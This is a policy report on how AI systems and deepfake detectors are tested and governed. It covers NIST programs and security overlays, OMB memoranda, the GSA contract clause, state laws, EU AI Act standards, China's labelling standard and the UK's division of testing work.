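| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report a 50% drop for video, but their individual scores give about 41%. These percentages measure the fall in AUC, not in the number of fakes caught. They understate the problem in one way, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and the open-source detectors therefore lost roughly nine-tenths or more of their advantage over guessing.

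In other ways the figure sounds worse than it should. Users tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the test was harder than a random sample of the internet. Much of the drop also seems to come from outdated training data. After training on part of the new material, the best video detector improved from 0.63 to 0.82, and the best audio detector from 0.58 to 0.92.

No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers estimated as the minimum for human analysts. They based that estimate on how often their labellers agreed, but people can agree and still be wrong. When the researchers could not determine from sources whether a recording was fake, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had also flagged it, which probably inflated the commercial detectors' audio results.

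Of the images that the best commercial detector flagged as fake, 99% were fake, but so were roughly 63% of all the test images. If the detector made errors at the same rates on a platform where 1% of images were fake, only about 40% of the images it flagged would be fake. Rounding in the published scores makes this estimate uncertain, but the accuracy of its flags would still fall sharply.

Other studies support the general finding. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested academic, government and commercial detectors on political deepfakes from social media. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, and simple changes could fool them, especially in video. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites tests in which ordinary reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Detectors have kept changing, so these results don't show how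 accurate today's products are.

### Guardians of Forensic Evidence

Police examiners face a different problem from platforms, because one false alarm could help convict an innocent person. NIST's Guardians of Forensic Evidence program is for examiners. It began with a small study of two image detectors, described in *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024). NIST trained both detectors on images from older generators and tested them on images from older and newer ones. One performed poorly on the newer images and the other performed well. The study showed that a detector can work on images from generators it wasn't trained on, but two detectors are too few to show how common this is.

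The AI Action Plan singled out this deepfake program in July 2025 as a possible guideline and benchmark. As of March 2026, NIST planned to release a first "challenge kit" that September, with tools, data and a benchmark system. It wanted both the examiners' assessments and the benchmark to be "courtroom ready".

When NIST last updated its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page on 17 August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, it was still developing the guideline and had no common benchmark. It had not yet published a planned request for information about how examiners work. NIST described the kit as a training package "rather than a rigid, final test". The kit would include sample media, scoring software and a document that explains how to evaluate a tool.

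Under the new approach, examiners would learn to build tests from the kind of evidence they handle, such as blurred surveillance footage. This makes sense because a detector that works on studio portraits may fail on footage from a car park camera. But if each agency uses different material, nobody can use the results to rank the tools. Small agencies may also lack enough genuine footage. An examiner who tests 100 genuine clips and gets no false alarms can only rule out false positive rates above about 3%.

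NIST plans to recommend ROC curves and AUC, along with new tests after every software update. AUC alone would not be enough for a court, because a defence lawyer would want to know how often the tool wrongly flags genuine footage of the type in question at the cutoff the examiner used. The guideline should therefore require that rate and its confidence interval.

NIST is also looking at live deception, such as a fake face on a video call. NIST's *PREP0003810 Job Description* (2026) advertised for a researcher to propose a framework for testing tools against real-time deepfakes and "injection", in which an attacker sends a system false video in place of the camera's. NIST hoped the work could become an ongoing test like its evaluations of face recognition.

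### Tests built outside NIST

Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS released a benchmark in July 2025 that covers far more generators than NIST's published tests. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that a few samples from many generators are more useful than millions from a few. Their dataset contains 250 images from each of 43 image generators and speech made by 40 methods, with noisy and stretched copies of every recording. It also includes images that the researchers altered to deceive detectors.

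Because the benchmark covers so many generators, it has only ten videos from each. A detector that caught eight of the ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Nearly all the items are synthetic, so a tester must add genuine ones to measure false positives well. The dataset is also public, and its makers can't stop companies from training on it. Roca and colleagues therefore advise buyers not to use it to judge commercial detectors. A buyer needs hidden test data like NIST's, preferably with the same range of generators.

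The benchmark also includes cases that journalists and human rights workers sent to WITNESS's experts. The experts labelled each case "likely manipulated", "likely authentic" or, if they could not reach a conclusion, "inconsistent". NIST's published tests use known answers and have no such category. But users often need to know when a file is too poor in quality to judge, and a test that forces a guess rewards tools for showing more confidence than the evidence supports.

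Inconclusive results are common. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of its cases produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor quality or unsuitable training data. Suppose a detector answers 64 of 100 cases and gets 58 right. A report that leaves out the unanswered cases will give the detector's accuracy as 91%, although it answered correctly in only 58% of all cases. Chandra and colleagues left out files that a detector couldn't process, so users should ask for both figures.

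TRIED, WITNESS's set of criteria, is a checklist rather than a dataset. It covers how a tool performs in real conditions, whether it explains its results, who can afford and use it, whether it works fairly across groups, how well it keeps up with new fakes, and how it fits into a fact-checker's work. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe cases that show why these criteria matter. Detectors could not reach a conclusion about a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan because radio speech was too unlike their training data. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake, and WITNESS's experts found it hard to prove that nobody had manipulated it.

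NIST's tests barely cover explanations, price or minority languages. Its plans for Guardians include poor-quality footage and newer generators, so the difference from TRIED may narrow. Two reviewers could use the TRIED checklist and disagree about whether a tool is "explainable", so it would work best alongside measured error rates. For example, a tester could give two groups of fact-checkers the same results, one group with an explanation and one without, and count how often each reached the right conclusion.

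### Tests for watermarks and signed records

NIST listed an October 2026 launch for a challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks, but it had not yet posted the evaluation plan. It could borrow from tests that researchers elsewhere have already designed. ICIP, an image-processing conference, included a watermarking challenge in its 2026 program, and JPEG Trust's rules for it require each entry to hide a random 100-bit message in a picture. In PAN's *Text Watermarking* task, software watermarks political speeches, the organisers alter the marked text, and the software then looks for the watermark. PAN scores both detection and how closely the marked text matches the original.

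A useful official test would need at least four parts:

- False alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly finds a mark in fewer than one in 10,000 pictures, testers need about 30,000 unmarked pictures without a single false alarm.
- Ordinary damage. Testers should crop, compress and screenshot marked pictures, and post them on real platforms.
- Attacks. One group should try to remove marks and another to forge them, both with and without access to the detector.
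- Quality. People should compare marked and unmarked versions of the same picture.

NIST listed no test of signed records in October 2026. The nearest equivalent is C2PA's conformance program, which the specification's supporters run. Signed records need a different kind of test, because software that checks a digital signature should give the same answer every time. Any wrong answer would therefore be a bug to fix rather than part of an acceptable error rate. A tester would give the software files with a changed pixel, an altered statement, a cancelled certificate or a certificate in someone else's name, as well as files with nothing wrong.

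Error rates would still matter for the parts of the system around the signature. Testers could post signed pictures on popular platforms and count how many keep their records. They could show people "valid" and "trusted" results and count how many understand the difference. For cameras that are supposed to recognise a photographed screen, they could photograph real scenes and screens and count how often the camera mistakes either one for the other.

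## How federal agencies and buyers use the guidance

Federal agencies that buy or use AI can ignore most of NIST's advice on how to test it. They lose some of that freedom when someone with more authority than NIST adopts the advice, which can happen in four ways:

- Congress can require agencies by statute to follow NIST's documents, as it does for computer security.
- OMB can instruct agencies to use a NIST method. Agencies have good reason to obey the office that supervises their budgets, but outsiders generally can't enforce the instruction.
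- A buyer can write the method into a contract, which binds the supplier that signs it.
- A state legislature can make following NIST's guidance a legal defence, or a court can accept it as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

### Binding security standards

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their computer systems according to standards that NIST develops and the Commerce Secretary approves. National security systems have separate rules. One of the standards requires agencies to choose their safeguards, called controls, from a NIST catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. A control might require an agency to limit who can change a database, or to check that nobody has altered its software.

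An agency first rates how much harm a breach of the system would do: low, moderate or high. The agency then takes the set of controls for that rating and adapts them to the system. An assessor checks that the controls work, and a senior official then signs an *authorization to operate*. Auditors review each agency's security program every year, so an agency that skips these steps risks a bad report.

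AI systems need this authorization too, but a control written for a database may not make clear how to handle a model's weights or training data. NIST is therefore preparing *overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. For example, an overlay could specify that the control on altered software also covers the weights of a model that detects fraudulent claims. The agency would store a hash of the approved weights and compare it with a hash of the working copy. The two would no longer match if an intruder had changed the weights to make the model overlook one company's claims.

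NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it instead released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, and asked for feedback by 13 February. The outline was still the newest document on the project's page when NIST gave the project its current name on 20 October 2026.

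NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes linking the SP 800-53 controls to the agency's draft on the misuse of powerful models if resources allow, but that draft appears to have stalled.

Finished overlays would not automatically bind agencies. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. It also plans to publish the overlays as interagency reports, a different series from SP 800-53, so an agency could argue that it need not use them until OMB requires it to. If OMB did, assessors could check the AI controls as part of the normal authorization, and NIST's AI guidance would be enforceable without a new law.

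This would cover only part of the guidance on AI, because the overlays are about keeping systems and data confidential, intact and available. A fraud-detection model could pass every security check and still wrongly flag thousands of people if nobody had tested its accuracy.

### OMB's instructions on AI

OMB deals with accuracy and fairness in its memoranda to agencies. Three are current:

- M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI.
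- M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it.
- M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds rules for buying large language models.

The White House's list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for any of them in early July 2026.

| Memo | Testing before use | Monitoring | Vendor documents | Mention of NIST |
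|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI, with tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Agencies should document a product's limits and the origin of its data, where practicable | None |
| M-25-22 | Realistic demonstrations and tests before award, where practicable | Encourages contract terms that make monitoring easier | Encourages agencies to get documents that help them track performance | None in its advice on planning and market research |
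| M-26-04 | No test by the agency required | Staff must be able to report outputs that break the memo's principles | Four kinds required, with more at the agency's choice | None |

M-25-21 has the strictest testing rules, but they apply only to *high-impact* AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. This category is separate from the security ratings under the 2014 Act, so a benefits model could have a moderate security rating and still be high-impact AI.

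Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train and supervise its operators, and collect feedback where appropriate. It must also give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. An agency must safely stop any use that does not comply.

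Many agencies can't examine a commercial model's code, weights or training data. OMB tells them to test it another way, such as by sending questions to the service and studying the answers. An agency can also give test data to the vendor and ask for the results, but then the vendor sees the questions and may later train on them. OMB separately advises agencies to check that vendors have not relied on known test data, a problem NIST covers in its draft guidance on benchmarks.

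Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with its reasons. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

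M-26-04 has the narrower purpose of carrying out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", under which the language models that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data (often called a card), resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can also ask for benchmark scores, bias tests and their methods, or details of training that affect accuracy. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach of the truthfulness or neutrality principles, the agency may be able to end the contract.

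Vendor documents are a weak substitute for testing the model. A common way to test for political bias is to give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the party they name. A vendor could report balanced answers to 50 pairs, but its buyers would need to know who chose the pairs and whether the model had been trained on them. A reseller may be unable to find out, because the developer decides what to share. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it.

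### The 2024 memoranda

M-25-21 replaced OMB's 2024 memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. M-24-10 set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, according to *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum*, a summary by AHIMA, an association of health records professionals. The Trump administration merged the two categories into "high-impact AI" and kept much of the required testing.

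Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also lists some differences from the earlier policy. Agencies originally had to comply by 1 December 2024, and the new memo gave them well over a year more. OMB also dropped some examples from its list of uses, including those in election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent.

The change affects NIST's role more than the amount of testing. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF and to write relevant NIST standards into contracts for generative AI. M-25-21 still requires tests but does not tell agencies whose methods to use, so two agencies can both comply and get results that nobody can compare. OMB may have wanted to leave agencies more freedom, and in April 2025 NIST had not yet published even a draft of its guidance on benchmark tests. The lack of guidance is a weaker reason now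 that NIST has published a final document on the statistics. OMB could, for example, tell agencies to report confidence intervals and refer them to that document.

### The GSA contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the government and negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. The clause makes some of these policies binding on suppliers.

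The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general and relied on M-25-22 to define American AI systems. GSA published it on 6 March and a revised draft, about data in large language models, on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final clause as a *class deviation*, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations before it formally changes them. The clause took effect on 19 October.

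Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes terms that give the government considerable power over a model it has bought:

- The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government".
- It may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.
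- The supplier must report within seven days a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less accurate.
- The supplier must make reasonable efforts to keep the model accurate and objective, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

The last term closely follows the principle of truthfulness in M-26-04. GSA removed most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had objected to. It also removed a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments", but the government can still test for ideological content.

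Suppliers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert's list of new definitions mentions NIST once, in a reference to SP 800-53, which GSA uses to define open source software rather than to specify how to test models.

That leaves a gap, because suppliers and officials need a way to decide whether a model has become materially worse. Suppose a supplier updates a model and its error rate on 200 questions rises from 6% to 9%. If the two results come from separate samples of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2 to +8 points, so the update may have made no difference. Testers would need about 1,200 questions in each sample to have a good chance of detecting a real 3-point rise. NIST's guidance explains how to do such calculations.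 By referring to it, GSA could reduce the risk that an official suspends a sound model or that a supplier dismisses a real decline as noise.

### One purchase from start to finish

An agency that pays disability benefits might want software that uses a large language model to read medical files and recommend whether to approve each claim. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits is high-impact, so the strictest rules apply. The table shows the main stages if the agency buys the software through a GSA contract that contains the new clause.

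| Stage | What the agency does | Why | NIST material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Brings together experts in law, privacy, security and benefits; decides that the use is probably high-impact | M-25-22 | AI RMF and the draft on designing evaluations (optional) |
| Market research | Has vendors demonstrate their software on realistic claims | M-25-22, where practicable | Draft on benchmarks (optional) |
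| Solicitation | Requests the four kinds of vendor document; sets performance targets and includes the clause | M-26-04, M-25-22 and GSA's policy | Any method the agency chooses to name |
| Award | Compares the bids, preferably with tests on claims the vendors have never seen | The terms of the solicitation | Drafts on evaluation and final guidance on statistics (optional) |
| Security | Assesses the controls and authorises the system | The 2014 Act and OMB policy | SP 800-53 (required) |
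| Acceptance | Tests the software, assesses its effects, gets an independent review and has an official accept the risk | M-25-21 and the contract | Drafts on evaluation and final guidance on statistics (optional) |
| Use | Monitors results and gives claimants human review | M-25-21 | AI RMF (optional) |

The solicitation is the agency's best opportunity to make NIST's guidance binding, because adding terms after the contract is signed would require the supplier's agreement and perhaps more money. The agency could set a limit on a specific error, such as recommending rejection of claims that deserve approval, instead of asking for "accurate" software. It could also specify the number of test cases and the statistical method.

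Suppose the limit is 5%. The agency tests the software on 400 claims that deserve approval, and the software wrongly recommends rejecting 14, or 3.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 5.8%, so the software fails if the contract requires the whole interval to be below the limit. With 1,000 claims and the same error rate, the interval would be about 2.5% to 4.8%, and the software would pass. A larger test would therefore help a supplier whose software has a true error rate below the limit.

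Software with an acceptable average error rate can still make serious errors that affect a small group. If 40 of the 400 claims came from people with a rare illness and the software got 4 of them wrong, its error rate for that group would be 10%. The confidence interval would be about 4% to 23%, too wide to show whether the software is less accurate for that group. The agency would need to test more of these claims before accepting the software for them, or have its own staff decide them.

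The agency also has to know which claims deserved approval. Some of its staff's past decisions were wrong, and software tested against them would score well for repeating those mistakes. A panel of experienced officers could instead decide a sample of claims again without seeing the original decisions or the software's recommendations. This would cost much more than using the old records, and M-25-21 does not specifically require it.

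A model that passes the acceptance test can still get worse if the supplier later changes it. The clause gives the supplier seven days to report a material decline, so an agency that decides 2,000 claims each working day could process 10,000 with the worse model before it learns of the decline. An agency would be safer if it negotiated notice before any update, kept the old version available, and reran the acceptance test on claims the supplier has not seen.

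### Labelling the government's own content

The government publishes photographs, videos and recordings of its own, and people may need to know whether a video of an official ordering an evacuation is genuine. Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 set out four steps for dealing with this problem:

1. The Commerce Secretary would report on tools for authenticating, labelling and detecting content within 240 days, by 26 June 2024.
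2. Within 180 days of the report, the Secretary would work with OMB on guidance about existing tools and practices.
3. Within another 180 days, OMB would tell agencies how to label and authenticate the official content they publish.
4. The council in charge of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, would consider amending them to reflect the guidance.

NIST's synthetic content report contributed to the first step. NIST described the draft as input for the Commerce Secretary's own report, which was to cover authentication techniques as well as the testing and auditing of authentication software. NIST also did some of the work planned for the second step by surveying existing tools and practices in the final version.

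When President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, OMB had not issued the labelling instructions and the purchasing rules had not changed. If officials had taken all the time allowed for each step, the labelling instructions would not have been due until 21 June 2025, five months later.

Some related work continued in defence and intelligence. In the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress had already required the Pentagon to set up a course on content provenance and a pilot program for its official photographs and videos. Rescinding the order did not cancel the pilot, because a statute required it. On 29 January 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Content Credentials*, an information sheet that recommends signed provenance records backed up by watermarks and fingerprints. Like NIST's report, the sheet is advice that civilian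 agencies can ignore.

None of OMB's three current memos requires agencies to label what they publish. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to ask for generative AI that could label its output or establish its provenance, but that memo is no longer in force. Under M-26-04, an agency may ask a vendor about features that show where a model's output came from, such as citations. For image and voice generators, OMB tells agencies to adapt the memo's document requests "where practicable". An agency could follow this advice and still buy an image generator that adds neither a watermark nor a signed record.

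Official content is one of the better uses for signed records because an agency controls its own cameras, editing software and website, and usually wants people to know that a picture came from it. The privacy risks are smaller than for a witness filming soldiers, although the agency would still have to remove sensitive locations and some staff names. If every official video had a trusted record, the absence of a record would also be a useful warning, at least on the agency's own website.

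### Evidence that agencies comply

Agencies have published plans for following OMB's instructions. The Small Business Administration, for instance, posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). M-25-21 required new plans within 180 days and requires an update every two years until 2036. These plans show that agencies have given the matter some attention, but not that they have tested their software.

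Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Congress's Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. That review predates the current memos, and agencies may have improved since, but the errors it found show why an inventory that lists no high-impact systems isn't good evidence that an agency has none.

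How agencies interpret "high-impact" may matter as much as whether they follow the rules for it. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring is high-impact. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably doesn't fall into the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

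The two positions can be consistent, because AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. Software that checks whether an application is complete is unlikely to be high-impact. But if software ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50, the software has in effect rejected the other 450, even though the manager makes the final choice. OMB says AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. An agency that relied on OPM's view without looking at how its managers used the rankings could skip tests that M-25-21 requires.

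Outsiders can't see much of the evidence that would settle such questions. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish plans, inventories and summaries of waivers, including waivers of testing, but not their test results or impact assessments. If agencies published error rates and sample sizes for high-impact systems, with exceptions for law enforcement and security, researchers could check the quality of the tests.

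The GSA clause has been in force only since October, so it is too early to judge how officials use it. If they suspend models under it, suppliers may challenge the tests behind those decisions. Both sides would then have to defend a testing method, which would provide another kind of evidence.

### State laws and courts

A few states have given NIST's AI guidance legal weight. Colorado's AI act of 2024, as passed, required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management program. It named the AI RMF as one of the frameworks for judging whether a program was reasonable. A company that found and fixed a violation could also use compliance with the framework as part of its defence. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect, so courts did not get an early chance to apply the framework.

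Texas passed a narrower law in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

These laws give companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance without requiring them to. Judges must then decide whether a company complied with a document that sets no threshold for compliance. A lender could map its risks, measure them carefully and then accept a high error rate. If the lender claimed to have followed the framework, a rejected borrower would argue that it had ignored the results. A court would have to examine the quality of the lender's decisions as well as its paperwork.

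The Texas defence refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, just as Colorado's referred to the latest version of the AI RMF. This keeps the law up to date as the technology changes, but it also gives federal officials some influence over state law. The AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. If NIST did so, a company might find it easier to claim the defence in a discrimination case, even though no state legislator had voted for the change.

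In ordinary negligence cases, American courts generally treat following a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. A company that ignored NIST's advice on testing could therefore have to explain itself to a jury, even if no statute mentions the advice. Pillsbury, a law firm that sells advice on such matters, says many organisations already treat the AI RMF as the "lodestar" for their AI programs. It gives no figures, but its account fits how companies behave when they expect someone to question their decisions later.

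## Standards bodies in other countries

The European Union (EU) and China have built standards into their AI laws. Like the United States, the United Kingdom relies mostly on voluntary methods, but it assigns testing and standards work to separate organisations.

| | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work | Congress, the president or the Commerce Secretary | The European Commission | The national internet regulator | Ministers for testing; the standards body and its members for standards |
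| Who writes the text | NIST for guidance, private committees for standards | A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations | TC260, a national committee | The AI Security Institute for test methods, the British Standards Institution for standards |
| Who tests | NIST, developers and outside laboratories | Usually the company selling the system | AI services and platforms, which add and check labels | The AI Security Institute for models, the Home Office and partners for deepfake detectors |
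| Must anyone comply? | Only if a law or contract requires it | Yes with the law, but the standards are optional | Yes | Only if a law or contract requires it |

### The European presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Phrases like "human oversight" are too general for an engineer to test against, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks for standards that make them specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process:

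1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC that lists the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act it named ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish each standard.
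4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A system that follows the standard then enjoys a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities that think it breaks the law have to prove it.

Suppose two companies sell hiring software, and only one follows a standard that the Commission has referenced. Both products may be legal. If a regulator has doubts, the first company can point to the standard, while the second has to show that its own methods satisfy the Act. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it takes on more work and legal risk.

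The European Commission specified in its request that the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A product can also have the presumption without being tested by an independent laboratory. Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so makers of hiring software, for example, assess their own products.

### Late standards and new dates

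The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that they were due by August 2025 but that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedure. National members normally comment on a draft in a stage called the Enquiry and later hold a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive Enquiry could skip that vote, and JTC 21 would address the comments in the next version. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but companies may start using a standard before JTC 21 has answered the objections to it.

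EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first standard to support the Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Before that date, following the standard gave a company no presumption of conformity.

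EN 18286 covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". A company could do all this well and still sell hiring software that overlooks good candidates. The Act's separate accuracy requirements would apply to that failure, and the standards for them are harder to write. After EN 18286 came out, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed 35 standards under development, including those on risk management and trustworthiness.

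An existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, couldn't fill the gap because the Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the Act's. A company that already follows it may have to do further work for the European market.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the deadlines, citing the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, so companies that had prepared on time had already paid for much of the work.

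The delay also exempts more products. If a company sold at least one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore benefit from releasing a product early. The exemption may not last long for AI software, which developers often redesign.

As with NIST's consortium, it is hard to tell who has the most influence on the text. The consumer group ANEC helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning. But by January 2025 an organisation was questioning the Commission about JTC 21's transparency and mix of experts. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One EU-funded fellowship program has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts to help with their costs. That averages less than €8,000 each, which would not cover years of meetings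 for a small charity.

### Marking content under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. It also requires people and organisations that publish deepfakes, or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, to tell their audience that AI was used.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

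Independent experts drafted a voluntary code, with the Commission's support, to help companies comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final version came out on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes two sections. The first has commitments for providers on marking and detecting images, audio, video and text.

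A provider can cite the fact that it follows the code as evidence of a serious effort, but this creates no presumption of conformity, and a regulator may still decide that the marks are inadequate. The code resembles NIST's synthetic content report in that respect. But European providers have to mark their output whether or not they follow the code, while no US federal rule of that kind backs NIST's report.

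### China's labelling standard

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released labelling rules and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on 14 March 2025. Both took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the standard. The central cyberspace office proposed and manages it, according to Geopolitechs' English translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The regulator therefore controls the standard as well as the rules, whereas the European Commission has to wait for private organisations.

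The standard requires two kinds of label:

- Explicit labels, which people can see or hear. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists text, superscripts, speech and rhythms as ways to signal "AI".
- Implicit labels, which software can read in a file's metadata.

If someone generates a picture of a flooded street with a Chinese AI service, the service must label it. Anyone who posts the picture must declare that it is AI-generated. The platform must check for labels, inform viewers and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The duty to preserve labels addresses the problem of platforms stripping metadata.

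The labels are still easy to lose. If a user takes a screenshot, crops out the visible label and lies about how the picture was made, the platform has to identify it by its own means, and the rules don't require it to run a detector. The hidden label records only the latest platform to distribute the file, so it can't show the full history that a chain of signed C2PA records can.

Cost was part of the reason for these limits. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports an official's explanation that the design avoids relying solely on complex watermarks and lets platforms choose methods that suit their abilities. Major platforms took part in trials of the system before it became mandatory.

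TC260 has also published voluntary guides on the details. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes one on metadata in image formats such as JPEG and PNG. The committee adopted it on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, so companies had little time to use it.

The evidence of compliance is weak. The official, Yu, said that major platforms had complied quickly and that labelling had expanded fast, but Yu works for the regulator that made the rules and has an interest in their success. A large number of labels is also hard to interpret without knowing how many items should have been labelled. If a platform labelled 10 million AI-generated items in a month, that would be 83% of them if users posted 12 million, but only 20% if users posted 50 million. Researchers could estimate the rate by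 posting AI-generated items from many services, some with their metadata removed, and counting how many the platform labelled.

### The British division of labour

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is not a government department, brings together the committees that write British standards. NIST does not write most American standards either, but the same agency can test a model, write guidance and prepare a zero draft for a standards committee.

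AISI can change a test as soon as it finds a fault, without getting a committee's agreement. It also has less reason than a standards body to defend an old method. But lessons from its tests will reach a British standard only if someone brings them to BSI's committees. The practical difference from the United States may be smaller than it appears, since NIST also divides the work between its center and its Information Technology Laboratory.

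BSI still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, although the UK has left the EU, so British experts can help write the standards for the EU's AI Act. BSI's website lists a JTC 21 project to explain how these standards fit together, and BSI says the project will help industry prepare for the Act. British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will have to meet the Act's requirements.

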